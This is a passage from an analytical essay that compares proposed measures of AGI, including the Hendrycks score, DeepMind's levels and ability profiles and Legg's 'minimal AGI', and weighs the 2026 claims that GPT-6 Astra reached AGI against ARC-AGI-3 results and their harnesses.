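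Aguilera Briones distinguishes the theory of human abilities behind the score from the weights and adapted tests. Psychologists developed the theory long before anyone wanted to use it to decide whether a machine is AGI, so they could not have designed it to favour a particular verdict. The weights and adapted tests are recent choices, which the people making the claim need to disclose. Hendrycks and colleagues disclosed the weights, which is why these calculations are possible.

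GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so changing the weights can't put GPT-4 ahead. The claim that GPT-5 was the more general system is therefore much safer than the claim that it was 57 percent of the way to AGI.

### Tests that people designed for people

IQ tests can be short because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who does well on a few reasoning puzzles will usually do well on others. A machine's abilities may not go together in this way. GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for finding its way through mazes, which would be very surprising in a person.

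A question can also measure different abilities in people and in an AI. One sample task for visual working memory is to watch the film *Wicked* and say who took credit for making Nessarose levitate. A person who answers correctly has probably watched the film, but a language model may have read a plot summary and could answer without seeing the film. Companies might even train their models on the test questions or very similar ones.

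"A Definition of AGI" recommends that graders rephrase questions or write new ones, and it treats passing a particular dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient for passing the task. These are good responses to the worry about memorised answers. The paper uses human abilities because people are the only general intelligence we have to study, but that doesn't establish that the ten abilities are the natural parts of an artificial mind.

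The difference matters when one weakness lowers the score in several places. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the AGI paper, and Laura Hiscott report how top models did on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people complete patterns of shapes. The models did worse than most people when they saw the pictures. When they read descriptions of the same puzzles, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer also found that enlarging a visual puzzle without changing its logic made models much worse at it. Khoja and Hiscott concluded that the remaining problem was probably sight more than reasoning.

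If they're right, some of GPT-5's lost reasoning points have the same cause as its lost vision points. GPT-5 lost 43 points in total, including six for visual processing, four for auditory processing, and six for holding images and sounds in working memory, so at least 16 came from tasks that involve seeing or hearing. One improvement in how models handle images could raise several of the ten scores together, and getting from 57 to 100 could be easier than it looks.

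### Does a notebook count as memory?

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage even though people were already giving AI systems ways to keep notes and search old documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model with a large working memory can reread an entire project each time it starts work instead of remembering it.

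They don't count this as memory for two reasons. Rereading takes a lot of computation and works badly once a task has lasted for days or weeks, because there is too much to take in. A search tool can also fetch a fact even if the model has learned nothing from its experience. For similar reasons, the hallucination test covers what the model knows without looking things up.

It is hard to draw the line between a workaround and a real ability. GPT-5 took the tests in "Auto" mode, which lets it decide to reason in writing before it answers. This also uses its strength in writing to make up for its weakness at solving problems in one step, but the results still counted toward its score. People use notebooks and calendars too, and we don't usually conclude that a surgeon who keeps good notes can't remember her patients. An AI made of several simple programs that work well together might never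 pass tests designed for a single mind, even if it could do everything a person can.

It would help to run the memory tests twice, once on the model alone and once on the whole product, including its notes and search. For example, a user might explain a new format for balance sheets on Monday, then ask for one in a new conversation on Friday without repeating the instructions. If the product reliably remembers such formats for months, the model's missing memory no longer matters much in practice. If it works for a week and then the notes become too long or contradict each other, the authors are right about the workaround. The software around a model can make a large difference. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did far better on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

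Full marks on memory storage would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 67 percent, so graders should state with any published score whether they tested the model or the product.

### Could an AI with a score of 100 do a job?

A system that scored 100 percent might not be able to work as an accountant or a nurse, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't say that it could. Their general knowledge tests cover things that most adults have had a chance to learn. The score doesn't include the tax law an accountant needs to know or the drug doses a nurse needs to know. The researchers use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

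Most of the sample tasks are also short and clearly stated. Planning and adapting to feedback are each worth one point in a hundred, although both take up much of a working day. Aguilera Briones adds that the definition doesn't say whether it is enough for an AI to answer well when asked. An employee also has to notice that a question needs asking.

Conversely, an AI could do useful work with a score well below 100. A company that transcribes interviews doesn't need software that can solve a maze. The score is better for finding what a system lacks, which is how Khoja and Hiscott use it, than for predicting which jobs it will take. Using it to predict jobs would require scoring many models, not just two, and checking whether those with higher scores also did better at real work.

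### The score is more than a year old

Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a score for any model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026 their website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Commentators continued to cite GPT-5's 57 percent. In *Do we already have AGI?*, for example, Todd set it beside the weaknesses of frontier models. That score is for a model from August 2025 and does not show how today's systems would do.

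Some of the most impressive progress since then couldn't raise the score. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so the OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in the summer of 2026 would earn the same 10. Capping the points makes sense for a comparison with a well-educated adult, who can't solve those problems. But with the cap, a rescoring would mainly measure whether companies have fixed the weaknesses their models had in 2025. If Brockman's 80 percent were a score on this scale, a model that still got zero for memory storage would have to average 89 percent on the other nine abilities to reach it.

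Khoja and Hiscott reviewed each weakness soon after the paper appeared. They expected ordinary research and engineering to fix nearly all of them, and had measurements to support this in several cases. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, an OpenAI model from May 2024 scored 43.8 percent and one from August 2025 scored 70.8 percent, while people average 88.9. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are in a space, the same two models scored 38.8 and 59.7 percent. They thought the weakness in sound was mostly a matter of priorities, because Sesame AI, a small startup, had better voice models than the largest companies. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30 percent of the questions in a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, which suggested that the problem could be reduced.

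Khoja and Hiscott's optimism had less support in two places. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to help, but they had no trend to cite. Memory storage was the only weakness they thought needed a breakthrough, about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Current models stop learning when their training ends, and a fix might require them to keep updating themselves as they work.

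Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a note on a later repost of his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that the newest models had made him more confident in that forecast.

Extending the past trend gives a similar date. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher, and at that pace a model would reach 95 around September 2028. The trend is a poor guide to the remaining points, though, because GPT-5 gained nothing over GPT-4 in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of its 43 missing points. Much of the earlier gain also came from adding sight and hearing to a system that had neither, and that gain can't be repeated.

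Khoja's forecast has a threshold, dates and probabilities, so it is much easier to check than Brockman's 80 percent, but someone still has to score the model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to produce different scores and leave readers to decide which grader is reasonable. Memory storage is worth 10 points, and a model can lose fewer than five points overall and still meet Khoja's threshold, so the forecast can't come true until a grader awards more than half the points for memory storage. If one grader counts a product's saved notes as memory and another doesn't, their scores could differ by as much as 10 points, which is enough to change whether the model meets the threshold.

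## Google DeepMind's levels and ability profiles

Google DeepMind has proposed two ways to measure progress toward AGI, neither of which produces a percentage. In 2023 its researchers published a scale of levels, and in March 2026 they published a method for comparing an AI with people on ten separate abilities. They didn't decide which result would count as AGI, but Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, has given a date and a probability for a weaker target he calls "minimal AGI".

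### The 2023 ladder

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks they do that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
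| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

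From Level 2 up, the levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. To be competent at writing English, for example, a system must match the median adult who is literate and fluent in the language. A general system's level depends on how it does at most tasks, not at its best ones. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots competent at short essays and simple code but only emerging at maths and factual accuracy, so they rated the chatbots Level 1 overall.

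Different levels correspond to rival definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues matched "Emerging AGI" to the view that the language models of 2023 already qualified, "Competent AGI" to many older definitions, and "Exceptional AGI" to the one in OpenAI's charter. Two people could therefore agree on the level of every system and still disagree about whether AGI existed in 2023.

Autonomy has its own scale, on which AI can be a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or an agent that works alone. More capable models make more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to allow. Someone could use a highly capable model only to check grammar.

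Morris and colleagues didn't build a test for their levels. They left open which tasks it should include, whether any should be compulsory, and how many a system must pass. They wrote that a system passing "the majority" of a future test could be assumed to have reached the level, but they also wrote that the required share would probably be "very high". A system that matched the median skilled adult on 60 percent of the tasks would be Competent AGI by the first standard but probably not by the second.

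Google DeepMind's researchers also wanted testers to keep adding tasks. This makes it harder for companies to train their systems for the test, but a system that hasn't changed could lose its level by failing the new tasks.

### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its staff a different ladder in July 2024. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, described its five levels:

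1. Chatbots that can hold a conversation.
2. "Reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools.
3. Agents that can take actions.
4. AI that can help with invention.
5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

Executives told employees that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Goldman noticed that AGI wasn't on the list, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it would arrive at Level 4, at Level 5 or later.

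OpenAI's levels describe what kind of work an AI does, while DeepMind's describe how well it does the work and across how many tasks. The two scales therefore don't match up level by level, though both have five levels above zero and both put the chatbots of the time on the first. AlphaFold is at the top of DeepMind's narrow column, and it helps scientists make discoveries, which seems to fit OpenAI's Level 4, but it doesn't reach OpenAI's Level 1 because it can't hold a conversation. OpenAI's list, as Goldman described it, also sets a standard of quality only at Level 2. The AI that lost $62,000 running a shop in San Francisco was attempting a small version of Level 5 work, and doing it badly.

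### Ten abilities and a human comparison group

DeepMind's newer method starts with the abilities a test should cover. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) chose ten abilities from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. The first eight are basic, and the last two combine them.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Perception | Separating the voices of people who speak at the same time |
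| Generation | Producing speech, code, mouse movements or the motions of a robot |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions but noticing an unexpected change |
| Learning | Picking up a skill by watching someone else |
| Memory | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing a valid conclusion from a set of premises |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
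| Executive functions | Planning, holding back an impulse, switching approach |
| Problem solving | Finding a solution that works in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Interpreting a social situation and responding appropriately |

The Hendrycks score also has ten abilities, but they don't include attention, metacognition or social cognition. They do include speed, which DeepMind's list omits. Burnell and colleagues would instead measure speed across all the tasks, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

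The evaluation has three steps. First, researchers give the AI a broad set of tasks, each designed to test a specific ability. The tasks should be private, so that the AI can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores regardless of the ability being tested.

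Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high school diploma.

Third, researchers combine the task scores for each ability and work out what percentage of the people the AI beat. The ten percentages make up the AI's profile. Each one needs a margin of error, partly because an AI can answer the same question very differently on different attempts.

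The newer method's comparison group differs from the 2023 ladder's, which can greatly change a model's percentile. Suppose that 50 people in a sample of 1,000 can program. A model that writes worse code than all 50, but better code than everyone else, is at the 95th percentile of the sample but would come last among the programmers. A percentile from the newer method therefore can't be converted directly into one of the older levels.

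Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, because a model performs differently on its own than in use. Under that rule, a product's saved notes could count toward its memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't allow. Burnell and colleagues concede that web search would spoil a test of historical memory, and suggest at least giving human test-takers the same tools.

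### Results that count against AGI, but none that confirm it

Burnell and colleagues described three kinds of profile with invented systems and didn't score any real ones. A system below the human median on one or more abilities would probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten abilities would probably do well in many. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the human sample, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

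Google DeepMind's researchers think a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten abilities can't match the generality of human intelligence. A profile showing such a gap could therefore refute a claim of AGI, but they didn't name a profile that would confirm one.

They also didn't define "lags behind", and the median would be a surprisingly hard standard to meet. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one tend to be good at the others, so the true share is higher. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the share is one in eleven. The other ten in eleven are below the median on at least one ability, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

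### The missing tests

When DeepMind published the method, half of the abilities lacked good tests. Burnell and colleagues named metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Burnell and Kelly (2026) added executive functions in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post announcing the paper. Researchers had useful tests for perception, problem solving and world knowledge, but many of the best were public.

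To help fill the gaps, DeepMind ran a competition with Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests. From 17 March to 16 April 2026, entrants could design tests for any of the five abilities and try them on leading models. The prizes totalled $200,000, with two awards of $10,000 for each ability and four grand prizes of $25,000. One entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), described the underlying problem as tests that mix up recall and reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or recognised an old one.

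The competition produced new tests. The blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is by one member of a pair that won a prize for executive functions. The pair also entered a metacognition test, which didn't win.

New tests are only part of the first step. The second step needs a large, representative sample of adults to do the same tasks, which is hard to arrange in a month. Without that sample, nobody can turn a model's score on a winning test into a percentile or put it in a profile.

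### Two systems, three verdicts

People could read the same complete profile and disagree about whether the system is AGI. Here are invented profiles for two systems, where each number is the percentage of people that the system beats.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 60 | 45 |
| Generation | 60 | 95 |
| Attention | 60 | 45 |
| Learning | 10 | 45 |
| Memory | 10 | 95 |
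| Reasoning | 60 | 95 |
| Metacognition | 10 | 45 |
| Executive functions | 60 | 45 |
| Problem solving | 60 | 95 |
| Social cognition | 10 | 45 |
| **Average** | **40** | **65** |

Suppose that AGI means reaching the 50th percentile.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Most abilities | AGI (6 of 10) | Not AGI (4 of 10) |
| Average ability | Not AGI (40) | AGI (65) |
| Every ability | Not AGI | Not AGI |

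The company that built A could announce AGI by counting abilities, and the company that built B could do it by averaging them. Both announcements would be accurate, but they would mean little if each company chose its rule after seeing the profiles.

The profiles also show how far each system is from meeting the strictest rule. If human scores follow a normal distribution, B needs to gain 0.13 standard deviations on each of its six weaker abilities to reach the median, while A needs to gain 1.28 on each of its four. B could pass on every ability after one modest upgrade, even though it currently fails on most of them.

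Measurement error is a particular problem for the strictest rule. Suppose a system is above the median on all ten abilities, and each test has a 90 percent chance of showing it. If the errors are independent, the system has only about a 35 percent chance of passing all ten tests. A fair version of the rule would need very accurate tests or some allowance for a narrow miss.

A profile keeps weaknesses such as A's poor learning and memory visible, but without a threshold it can't settle a forecast. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind didn't set one because they thought levels would be more useful than a single endpoint, as they have been for self-driving cars. Burnell and colleagues added that researchers still need to find out how a weakness in each ability affects real work. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from DeepMind's new institute, also presents general intelligence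 as a continuum.

These are good reasons to doubt that there is a natural line between AGI and everything below it, but forecasters can still choose a line. Speed limits are somewhat arbitrary too, and drivers can still tell whether they have broken one. DeepMind could keep the profile and also announce in advance the rule it would use to decide whether a system counts as AGI.

### Legg's minimal AGI

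Legg has long thought AGI is hard to measure. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, he said it's much easier to build a test for one specific thing than for generality.

Shane Legg has since distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expected minimal AGI in roughly two years and full AGI three to six years after that.

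How hard it is to reach minimal AGI depends on what "most people" means. For a single ability whose tasks are ranked from easy to hard, an AI must do everything the median person can do if "most" means more than half. If it means nine in ten, the AI only has to match someone at the 10th percentile.

*Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's launch essay defines AGI differently, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which is closer to Legg's full AGI. Legg and his co-authors wrote that current systems still failed at some basic tasks but that they expected those gaps to close soon. Legg also told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

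In August, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and also sits on the institute's board, proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI. If passing requires discoveries like Einstein's, almost no human would pass, so his forecast and Legg's can't be compared by date alone.

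Legg's earlier estimate was a 50 percent chance by 2028, which he repeated in a TED conversation quoted in *Lessons from Shane Legg*, a collection of his remarks. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at about 65 percent. If both estimates have the same deadline, his estimate rose by about 15 percentage points. If "by 2028" included 2028 itself, he became more optimistic than that increase suggests, because he also shortened the deadline by a year.

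The new forecast left about 13 months. If the chance is spread evenly, 65 percent over that period is about 8 percent a month, and if minimal AGI hasn't arrived by the end of June 2027, the chance for the rest of the year should be about 38 percent. Legg might reasonably expect most of the chance to fall late in the year. If so, he could say that now, and people could check how his estimate changes before the deadline.

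### What would decide the forecast

Legg has also proposed a test for minimal AGI. An AI must first pass a comprehensive set of the cognitive tasks that people typically do. Teams of people then spend months looking for weak points, with full access to every detail of the system. If they find none, it has reached minimal AGI.

The search is the best part of this proposal because a company can prepare for a fixed list of tasks much more easily than for clever people who are free to invent new ones. Legg's test also has a clear criterion for failure.

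Read literally, though, the rule is too strict. Months of searching would reveal weaknesses in anyone, such as falling for optical illusions or getting simple sums wrong when tired. A fair rule would count a failure only if most people in a comparison group could do the same task under the same conditions. The human sample in DeepMind's 2026 method would be a good comparison group.

The forecast also needs a rule about timing. If a company finishes a system in November 2027 and the search lasts until March 2028, minimal AGI should still count as having arrived before 2028, provided that the teams test the November version and the company doesn't fix it during the search. If the search has to end before 2028 and takes three months, the system must be ready by the end of September 2027.

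Someone other than Legg or his employer should choose the tasks and the teams. Outsiders could refute a claim of minimal AGI with an ordinary subscription and a few tasks that most people find easy, but they would need the company's help to confirm one, because Legg's test requires full access to the system.

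## GPT-6 Astra and the announcement that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 6 September both OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia had said that AGI was here. Unlike claims of percentage progress, these announcements concern a particular model that people can test, but neither man said which test Astra would have to pass to count as AGI. On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950.

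### From "the AGI era" to "AGI has arrived"

Axios reported that Greg Brockman ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

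Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but he now thought it had come in bits and pieces and that it was reasonable to call Astra the first AGI, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). A claim that an era has begun is hard to refute. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares the AGI era to the smartphone era, which began with a phone that lacked many of today's features.

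Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang's post also mentioned the 400,000 chips that OpenAI would use next. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

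Huang had already claimed in March that AGI had arrived. His standard then, suggested by the podcaster Lex Fridman, was an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion, and Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable forever (Fortune, 2026). On an earnings call in August, he described the AGI milestone as senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In September, he didn't mention the $1 billion standard. An analyst told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that until someone sees one, "it's a hypothetical".

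Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He preferred a list of ten tasks he had written with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. But in his first post on Astra, quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that several reports suggested "a genuine advance". He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra was building them.

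### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society began by noting that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It compared Astra's public results with a long list of proposed tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game to recent benchmarks, and warned that researchers had not directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities those tests cover.

In the imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. The society had no result for Astra on this test and relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The best-known result is from 2025. *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia-style article on a blog, reports that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time in five-minute conversations run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Astra could probably do as well, but OpenAI designed it to operate software,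 and a newer model isn't automatically better at passing for a person.

The society also fell back on earlier models for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes if it originates something that its designers can't explain from its design. The test was hard to pass for programs that people wrote line by line. Developers of language models can't trace most of what their models write back to the design, so almost any chatbot would pass on a literal reading.

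Three of the other tests on the society's list need a body, a job or several years. The coffee test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. Astra has no body, so someone would have to connect it to a robot, and a failure might be the robot's fault. Ben Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and earn a degree. Passing degree-level exams without going to class, which language models can already do, is a much easier test. A model that enrolled in September 2026 would graduate around 2030, and its makers would have replaced it long before then.

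Under Nils Nilsson's employment test, a machine must do an economically important job at least as well as the people who do it now. Of the three tests, it is the one an employer could run today and the closest to OpenAI's own definition of AGI. The Astra results that the society lists are all benchmark scores, not results from real jobs, and OpenAI reported most of them itself. The scores are very uneven. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, but 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Some of that spread may only reflect how hard each benchmark was designed to be.

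In April, Brockman described AGI as a system that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. That is well short of "almost any" task, unless skilled people also fail about a quarter of the test.

### A set of games with no instructions

The result that drew the most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players must work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The games rely only on basic ideas, such as objects and counting, so a model gains little from training on most of the internet.

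ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public before launch. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by the players who finished it. Because players who gave up don't count, the baseline is harder to beat than the median for everyone who tried would be. If only half the players finish a level, the median finisher did better than three quarters of those who tried. ARC Prize counts actions because, unlike a record of wins and losses, they show how much experience a player needed before the game made sense.

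Astra's score depended heavily on its harness. A model doesn't automatically retain its reasoning between requests, so the harness has to supply whatever should carry over. ARC Prize's standard harness gives the model the game and any notes it has saved. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings.

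| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores usually compared, 62.7 and 99.9, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The effort setting greatly affects Astra's score when it has only its notes, but hardly at all when it keeps its reasoning. This suggests that Astra understood most of the games and lost points in the standard harness because it lost track of what it was doing.

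### Which score answers "can it do this?"

For that question, 99.9 percent is the better answer. According to ARC Prize, the adapter manages memory and doesn't supply hints about the games. The people in the baseline group also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, and would surely have done worse if they had kept only their notes after each turn. With its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average.

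The 62.7 percent score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same simple interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should solve the games in the standard harness. That requirement is fair, since knowing what to write down is a useful skill, but nobody applied it to the human players.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the software. The harness clearly matters, but Astra scored eight times as high in the standard harness as the 7.8 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch, which may explain why Forlini's article gives 66 percent for the standard harness while ARC Prize now gives 62.7 percent.

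In a third setup, Astra could also write and run code. For the maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize warns against comparing results from this setup with the human results, because the people had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. The 99.9 percent score in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, comes from the harness that preserves reasoning, and quotations of the score should mention this.

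### Why a perfect score doesn't settle the matter

By November, several models had caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The page doesn't label the harness, but its figure of 99.95 for GPT-6 matches the run with reasoning preserved. The best models now score at or near the maximum, but the test is still very hard for small ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI and 2.82 percent on the third.

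ARC Prize nevertheless denies that any of this shows AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test that ability only on problems with fixed rules and a definite goal, and much of life has neither. When ARC Prize launched the test, before it had seen Astra's score, it said that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

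ARC Prize replaces each test once models master it, so no score can confirm AGI. According to Bauschard, ARC-AGI-4 will focus on invention, which ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop considers the main remaining gap. If the aim is still to find what separates AI from people, ordinary people will have to be able to pass that test too. The series could still confirm AGI if its designers spent years looking for a test that ordinary people pass and leading models fail, and couldn't find one.

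### The proof that Astra didn't find

Within days of the AGI announcements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The problem asks whether the standard equations for the flow of fluids always have well-behaved solutions, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. According to the AGI Society, an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the proof, so its discovery should not be counted as evidence for Astra. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer can check, and verified it.

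The proof is therefore good evidence about what OpenAI has and much weaker evidence about Astra. Someone could reasonably think the unreleased model is AGI and Astra isn't. Brockman's "we're there" would then be right about the company, and Huang would be wrong to credit Astra.

Counting the achievements of several models together also makes AI look more general than any one of them is. If one model proves theorems and another books flights, a customer who needs both still has to find a model that can do both, or connect the two and test the combination.

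Critics need to say which system they used, too. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described asking an AI to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. He was using GPT-5.6, not Astra, and Forlini reports that Brockman had told reporters computer use was an especially important part of what was new in Astra.

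### The case that AGI is here

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, its designer, ARC Prize, expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. Astra needed fewer than people did. Supporters of the claim can point to this failed prediction, which is better evidence than a high score on a test that everyone expected models to pass. The result also helps them answer critics who had long said that language models only look clever because they have seen something similar before, since these games were supposed to be unlike anything in their training.

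Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who dates AGI to the first large language models, has a more general argument. He told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else. A chess program can only play chess, but a language model, which also learns a single task, needs a great deal of knowledge about the world to predict the next word well. People can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess or compose music, but he thinks a language model's linguistic and reasoning abilities are inseparable. On this view, Astra is an improvement on earlier AGI systems rather than the first one.

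The research company Forrester judges Astra by a definition it wrote in advance, in August 2025, which describes AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. At the time, it expected the first stage, "competent" AGI, between 2026 and 2030. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* finds that Astra builds tools well, learns within a single session and collaborates unreliably, and concludes that AGI is here. It also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts toward superintelligence, because he helped write *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with a different and partly harder list.

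Forrester was right to publish its criteria a year early, but the result is less impressive than the headline. Forrester graded its own forecast and judged that Astra narrowly met two of the three criteria. Its first stage also requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is a strange description of general intelligence. Forrester also says Astra wrote code libraries during the run that scored 62.7 percent, but ARC Prize observed them in the separate setup that allowed code.

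### The case that it isn't

Much of the case against Astra is that it doesn't keep what it learns once a task ends. Huxiu points out that Astra invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves in the ARC games, then discarded it and started the next game from nothing. Forrester concedes that Astra's learning is lost in this way. An employee who had to relearn her job every morning wouldn't keep it for long, even if she learned quickly. But Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its network or in a scratchpad, as long as it adapts to what its user needs. He added that scratchpads had already gone further than seemed reasonable.

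Other critics expect Astra to fail at easy tasks. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things" that Astra gets wrong and an eight-year-old gets right. He also noted that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, how well a system adapts to new problems. Walsh's prediction is easy to check, at least for tasks that aren't physical, and it resembles Shane Legg's proposal to let teams search for weaknesses. Before Astra came out, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued more broadly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims of AGI confuse benchmark results with flexibility in the real world.

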